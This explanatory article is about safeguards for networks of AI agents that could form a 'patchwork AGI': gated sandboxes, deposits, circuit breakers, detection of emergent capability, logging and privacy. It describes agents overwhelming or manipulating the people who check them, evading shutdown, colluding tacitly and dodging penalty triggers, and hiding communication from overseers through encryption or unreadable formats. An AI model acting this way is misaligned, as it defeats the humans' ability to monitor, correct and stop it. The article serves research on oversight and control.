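The plan starts by separating the market from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Complete separation would make the market nearly useless because agents couldn't, for example, buy anything from an outside shop. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a sandbox with gates. Agents get outside data only through approved connections, and a person checks their code, payments and messages before these affect the real world. Each gate makes the network more useful, but a dangerous capability could also escape through it.

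Humans may be too slow to check a whole network's actions. If a network takes 10,000 consequential actions an hour and each needs a two-minute check, 333 people must be checking at any moment. Staffing that around the clock takes about 1,400 employees working 40-hour weeks. Checking a random 1% of actions needs only three or four people at a time, but would miss a single catastrophic action 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a highly capable network might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it.

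A more practical rule would be to approve small, reversible actions automatically and send only large or irreversible ones to a person for review. However, this would miss harm caused by many small actions together, as with the ten car-charging agents.

The plan also assumes that somebody puts the agents in the market, but the companies whose products might form a patchwork AGI have no duty to join. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes networks by how much governance their agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on shared rules, or agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody can enforce rules. Most of the four-layer plan could work in the first two settings, but an unplanned patchwork AGI seems most likely to appear on the open internet.

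Payment systems may be the most promising place for a gate, because even agents on the open internet usually need them to buy things. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services at about the same time. These systems help trace purchases, but they don't cover agents that exchange services for free.

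Approving connections is also becoming harder as agents write tools for each other. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that the share of Model Context Protocol servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

### The price of safer agents

An agent that checks its own work costs more to run and answers more slowly. If customers can't tell which agents are safe, the cheaper ones will win their business. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. This could work where an unsafe agent would harm its buyer. But a shop that profits from collusion has no reason to pay extra for a pricing agent that won't collude.

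The plan relies on taxes to deal with harm to outsiders. If one agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing text, searches become slower and less accurate for every other agent that uses it. The market could charge a high fee for adding text that is 95% redundant and a low one for adding new, verifiable information. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction to discourage agents from flooding each other with requests.

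A simulation in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives little support to a general tax. Raising the tax from zero to 10% reduced the agents' total welfare from 136 to 109, while toxicity, the measure of harmful interactions, stayed at about 0.30. This is plausible, because a flat tax makes harmless interactions more expensive too. The database fee is better designed, but it requires measuring how redundant a text is, and redundancy is sometimes useful. More frequent audits did not reduce toxicity in the simulation either.

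### Identities and deposits

Under the plan, every agent has an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, and a central directory links it to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. If an agent creates another agent, the same owner is responsible for both.

The link to an owner matters because software can create new identities with almost no effort. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many agents that vouch for each other, so a reputation system counts one opinion many times. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or roughly 88 agents per person.

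Technical standards for such identifiers exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues them to agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Identities are also hard to withdraw, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check them. Current systems instead let identities expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

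A verified owner can pay a deposit, which the market keeps if the agent causes harm. Suppose an owner could gain G by letting her agent cheat, and the market detects cheating with probability d. Cheating doesn't pay if the deposit D satisfies

D > G/d

If cheating would gain $1,000, the deposit must exceed $1,250 if the market detects 80% of cheating, but $20,000 if it detects only 5%. Deterring tacit collusion and other harms that are hard to detect would therefore require very large deposits.

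*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, recommends a deposit of about 3.76 times a high-risk task's value, including a safety margin. For a $10,000 task that takes 30 days, the owner would have to lock up $37,600. That would cost her about $309 if she could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money, or $927 if she had to borrow it at 30%. *AgentCity* concludes that only operators with cheap capital could rationally take on such tasks, so deposits may favour large companies.

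Mistaken penalties could cost owners more than tying up capital in deposits. Tomašev and colleagues want an independent AI overseer to decide whether an agent was malicious or negligent. If the overseer wrongly rules against 1% of honest work, an honest owner loses an average of 3.76% of each task's value, which could exceed her profit margin. A deposit also can't deter an agent that pursues its own goal regardless of its owner's losses.

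Relying on reputation takes fewer resources, but it can tempt an agent to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that can either protect its reputation or exploit it once for a large gain. A good reputation brings the agent more honest business, but also gives it more to steal. Cheating becomes more attractive if the agent can keep part of its reputation afterwards.

### Circuit breakers and network shutdown

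Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, and Tomašev and colleagues want similar circuit breakers for agents. A sudden rise in transactions, a group that monopolises computing power, or a burst of newly created tools could trigger one. The market would first slow down or charge the agents involved more. In a serious case, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone analysed the problem. In an emergency, it could also disable tools that let agents modify themselves.

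The simulation of taxes and audits also covered circuit breakers, with mixed results:

| Threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |

Compared with the loosest setting shown, a threshold of 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8% and welfare by 26%. The strictest setting was worse on both measures. An operator who has to guess the right threshold for a real network could therefore easily make things worse.

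Attacks can spread faster than people can respond, which makes automatic shutdowns hard to avoid. If the number of compromised agents doubles every minute, it grows about a thousandfold during a ten-minute delay. But an automatic shutdown can do harm if hospitals or food suppliers depend on the network. Exempting essential services would reduce that harm, though an attacker would then try to make its agents look essential.

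Shutting down a network is much harder than shutting down one agent. If each of 1,000 agents stops 99% of the time when ordered to, an average of ten keep running. At 99.9%, there is still a 63% chance that at least one keeps running, and it may be able to start new copies. The operator must also find every task the agents have passed to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track all delegated work and to have a safe way of resuming it after a false alarm.

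No single operator can stop a problem that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues found no standards body that had brought operators together to arrange a joint halt. They also found it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt, which might cause heavy losses.

### Detecting a general intelligence made of parts

The plan's most ambitious measure is to search for what Tomašev and colleagues call proto-AGI signatures. An analyst would draw the network as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line between agents that interact. The analyst would then look for stable, tightly connected groups, especially those gaining resources and suddenly solving harder problems.

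A graph of this kind shows connections but not abilities. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) mapped 626 registered agents and 1,567 links of trust between them without reading any messages. The agents had described their own skills with tags such as "analytics" and "debugging", and nobody had checked these descriptions. A tight cluster labelled "analytics" might therefore be a powerful research team or a group of agents with little analytical ability.

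A network can also become more capable while its graph stays the same, for example when a better orchestrator makes fewer errors but sends the same number of messages to the same agents.

Detection would be fairly easy if somebody already knew how abilities combine. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes a method that starts from a list of abilities and a set of rules, such as "chemical knowledge plus access to a laboratory makes synthesis possible". A program adds every ability whose prerequisites are on the list, then repeats this until nothing new appears. The paper proves that the time needed grows only modestly with the size of the problem. The hard part is writing the rules, because the most important combinations may be ones nobody has thought of.

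Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, offers a mathematical theory of early warning. In his model, agents earn more if they take complementary roles, such as leader and follower, and they choose roles by observing each other's past behaviour. Stable roles emerge without planning once a quantity called the loop gain exceeds 1:

loop gain = identity persistence × cognitive capacity × channel fidelity × schema strength

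Channel fidelity is how accurately agents can read each other's status, and a schema is a shared convention about who does what. Below the threshold, an operator should already be able to tell from variations in the agents' identities whether roles will emerge step by step or suddenly. This could give the operator time to act, for example by making the channel less accurate.

According to the theory, doubling the persistence of identities doubles the loop gain, so the permanent identities that make agents accountable in the four-layer plan could also help them organise. However, the theory rests on mathematics and simulations, and it predicts that roles will emerge, which is a long way from general intelligence.

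Nobody appears to have validated a detector of joint general capability, and doing so seems difficult without a known example to test it on. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a detailed system for governing agents but acknowledges that the system has no such detector. The system monitors individual agents and pairs, but not larger groups. Reid and colleagues add that the open internet has no platform from which anyone could observe the whole network.

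Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous groups and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one group in 100,000 is dangerous, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every dangerous group it catches. An operator could use the graph to choose suspicious groups, then test copies of those groups on tasks that no member can do alone. These tests would measure capability directly, but they need the owners' cooperation and agents that don't hide what they can do.

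### Liability and insurance

Regulation is meant to deal with harm that the other layers don't prevent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding a group of agents liable as a whole, like a company, and they want agents to carry insurance. Insurers could refuse to cover agents that have no off switch, and markets could admit only insured agents.

Insurance for AI agents is difficult to price when the agents share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million claim in a year. If the risks are independent, it can expect about ten claims and keep enough money to pay them. If the agents all run on one model and fail together, the average annual cost is still $10 million, but in a bad year the insurer owes $1 billion.

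### Institutions and fewer connections

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training can't guarantee how an agent will behave once it has incentives to break the rules, so the institutions around it must make compliance its best choice. They propose a "governance graph", a public document that lists the statuses an agent can have, what moves it from one to another, the penalties, and how it can regain good standing. The proposal builds on the four-layer plan more than it competes with it.

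Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper. In each round of a simulated market, two firms run by AI agents chose how much to make of several products. The firms could collude without exchanging messages by each specialising in a different product. The researchers compared a market without rules, one with a written ban on collusion, and one in which a program detected suspicious patterns and imposed penalties. They ran each version 90 times, across six combinations of models.

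Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% of runs with the written ban and 5.6% of runs with penalties. GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the written ban than without any rules. The penalties were heavy, with fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. Of the 90 runs, 81 led to at least one warning, fine or suspension.

This is good evidence that enforcement can change agents' behaviour when a ban alone doesn't. But the program that imposed the fines and the researchers' collusion score both relied on how much the firms specialised and how concentrated the market was, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines. Total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines probably caused some of that drop. The prices customers paid would be a better test of collusion.

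The trial also raises the question of how much to tell agents about enforcement. Its governance graph is public, so agents can see the penalty for a violation. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the triggers secret, because an agent that knows the limit could stay just below it. Tax authorities combine the two approaches by publishing the rules but not how they choose whom to audit, and an agent market could do the same.

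Evans and colleagues imagine institutions that check each other, much as branches of government do. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI might review the risk assessments of a government agency's AI. This would protect against abuse by any one institution, but it would work less well against errors that all the systems share because they run on similar models.

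Another approach is to limit which agents can contact each other. If 100 agents can all contact one another, there are 4,950 channels. Dividing them into ten groups of ten, with one gateway agent in each group that can contact the other gateways, reduces this to 495. An error or attack that starts in one group must then pass through a gateway to reach another. Tomašev and colleagues include a version of this in which smaller markets exchange requests through slow, closely monitored gateways.

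Separating agents into groups prevents specialists in different groups from combining their skills directly, which is much of what makes a network useful. Still, this is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt today, because a company can restrict its own agents without waiting for anyone else. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies limit which outside agents their own may deal with and how much is at stake in those dealings. Having fewer connections also reduces the number of copies of personal data, whereas many of the other safeguards require collecting more of it.

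### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

To trace harm to its source, Tomašev and colleagues want agents' actions and decisions recorded in a log that nobody can alter. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain from that point on. This can help reveal a company's attempt to hide what its agent did, but it also means that the record of a patient's trip to a clinic can't be deleted at her request without breaking the chain.

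A partial solution is to store the encrypted details outside the log and put only their fingerprint in the chain. Destroying the encryption key then makes the details unreadable and leaves the chain intact. The fingerprint must be calculated from the details and a secret random number, which the company also destroys. Otherwise, somebody could recover a birth date, for example, by calculating the fingerprints of all 30,000 or so possible dates and seeing which one matched.

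Even then, the log may show that two agents exchanged something at a certain time, and the other companies still have their copies. Erasure can also destroy evidence. An investigator who later suspects the travel agent of overcharging patients could prove that a record existed but could not read it. Keeping the details for a fixed period, such as 90 days, is a reasonable compromise for most tasks, but some harms take longer to discover.

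The log also needs limits. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat logs as a separate place where data can leak, because an agent may need a fact briefly without needing to record it.

### Verified owners and anonymity

A directory that links every agent to a legal name would list people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone whose agent is looking for a refuge from a violent partner. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an agent could prove that a registered person owns it without identifying that person.

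The agent could also show a code calculated from its owner's secret credential and the name of the market. An owner always gets the same code in a given market, so she can't pose as ten people there. Her codes in different markets don't match, so the markets can't combine their records by comparing codes.

The proof shows only that the credential is valid, not that the agent is safe or that the owner hasn't rented her credential to somebody else. The issuer must still check her identity once, and her agent's behaviour might later reveal who she is.

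Owners can post deposits anonymously, but suing them requires their names. The market could keep each owner's name encrypted and divide the key among five independent bodies, so that any three together could reveal the name. If each body has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.1%. However, the arrangement offers no protection in a country whose government controls all five.

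### Monitoring and data minimisation

Checking only the final answers misses most leaks between agents, so a monitor has to read the internal messages too. If those messages include a patient's diagnosis, the monitor also receives it and may be the only party with every piece of information about her.

Overseers could begin with metadata, such as which agents contact each other and how often, and read messages only after an alarm. But metadata can also be sensitive. An agent that contacts a fertility clinic, an insurer and a taxi firm within an hour reveals a good deal about its user. Waiting for an alarm also does little to limit the intrusion if about 1,000 alarms are false for every real one.

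Information-flow control reduces how much anyone has to read. The system labels each piece of data with its permitted recipients and blocks any message that would send it to anyone else. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, in which a separate program enforces such rules even if an attacker has tricked the language model. The patient's diagnosis could be labelled "clinic and insurer only", so the travel agent would not receive it.

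Someone has to write the rules, and the labels on data tend to become more restrictive as agents combine it. If the clinic and the insurer may see the diagnosis, and the clinic and the travel agent may see the pick-up time, only the clinic may see a summary containing both. Eventually a person has to approve exceptions, or the work stops. The labels also don't protect data once it reaches a company that ignores them. Reid and colleagues note that an agent can also reveal a secret through a pattern of refusals, such as turning down every meeting on a Tuesday afternoon.

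### Computing without pooling the data

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the training data in one place. For example, several hospitals can each train a copy of the model on their own patients' records and send only the changes in its parameters to a central server. The server averages these changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends back the updated model.

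The model changes that participants send can still reveal something about the patients, and so can the finished model. Erasing one patient's data from the finished model is as hard as erasing it from any other trained model. A dishonest participant can also send changes that damage the model.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many cases of an infection they have in total. The first has 12 cases and splits this into the random-looking numbers 412, 873 and 727, which add up to 2,012, or 12 if everyone ignores the thousands. It keeps one number and gives one to each of the others. The other hospitals do the same with their counts, 7 and 20. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, 39, again ignoring the thousands.

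No hospital learns another's count from the numbers it receives. But the total can reveal data, because two hospitals that share their counts with each other can subtract them from 39 to get the third hospital's count. The method also can't detect false counts, and it is far too slow for many tasks that involve large AI models.

### Twenty small releases

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. The publisher adds random noise, so that the result would be nearly as likely if her data were missing. Formally, a method M has a privacy loss of at most ε if

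Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results and every two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data.

An ε of 0.5 gives strong protection because e^ε is then about 1.65. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the patient is in the data could raise that estimate to at most about 1.6% after seeing the result.

Now suppose 20 agents each publish a result based on data about the same people, with a privacy loss of 0.5 each. Under basic composition, the losses add up to 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. The same observer could go from 1% to 99.6% sure. The real loss may be much smaller than this upper limit, but the guarantee is almost worthless. Advanced composition gives tighter limits when there are many very small losses, but here its limit is about 18, even with a one-in-a-million allowance for exceptions, which is worse than 10.

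An observer can average out the noise, which weakens its protection. Suppose 20 agents each publish the same count of patients with a certain diagnosis, adding independent noise of the standard kind. One published figure, rounded to the nearest whole number, is right about 22% of the time. The average of all 20, rounded the same way, is right more than half the time. Someone who knows every other patient's diagnosis could then often work out the last one.

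To keep the total loss at 1, each agent could use only 0.05. Its typical error would grow from 2 patients to 20, which might not matter for a national survey but would make a small clinic's figures useless. The 20 companies would also need to agree on how to share the total, and somebody would have to keep count. Losses accumulate only for people who appear in more than one agent's data, so whoever kept count would need to know which companies hold data on the same people, which is itself sensitive.

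Differential privacy also doesn't help when an agent needs an exact fact about one person. For example, an insurer can't approve a treatment based on a randomly altered diagnosis.

### What privacy hides from overseers

A technique that hides data from other members of a network can also hide it from the people who oversee the network. Two shops' agents could use secure multiparty computation to find the price that maximises their joint profit without revealing their costs to each other. A regulator who intercepted the messages would see only random-looking numbers. A server that receives only the sum of the hospitals' changes to a model can't identify which hospital is sabotaging it. Differential privacy can obscure the small, unusual groups that a search for emerging general intelligence is supposed to find.

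Agents may also become hard to oversee even if they don't encrypt their messages. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could gradually adopt compressed formats that people can't read, simply because these are more efficient. An operator could require a readable explanation with every message, but the explanation might not match what the message does.

Zero-knowledge proofs could partly resolve the conflict between oversight and privacy by letting an agent prove that it followed a rule without revealing the underlying data. For example, it could prove that its encrypted message contains no data labelled as a diagnosis, or that it calculated a price from its own costs alone. But this works only for rules that somebody can state precisely in advance, so it would do little to reveal a new form of collusion or a dangerous combination of skills.

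To detect some harms, an overseer probably needs some way to read the messages that AI systems in a network send each other. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured a market's central infrastructure, whether powerful people or a patchwork AGI, could disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. If that infrastructure included an overseer's decryption key, they could also read everyone's private messages. Dividing the key among several bodies reduces this danger but also slows the response to an attack that can spread in minutes.
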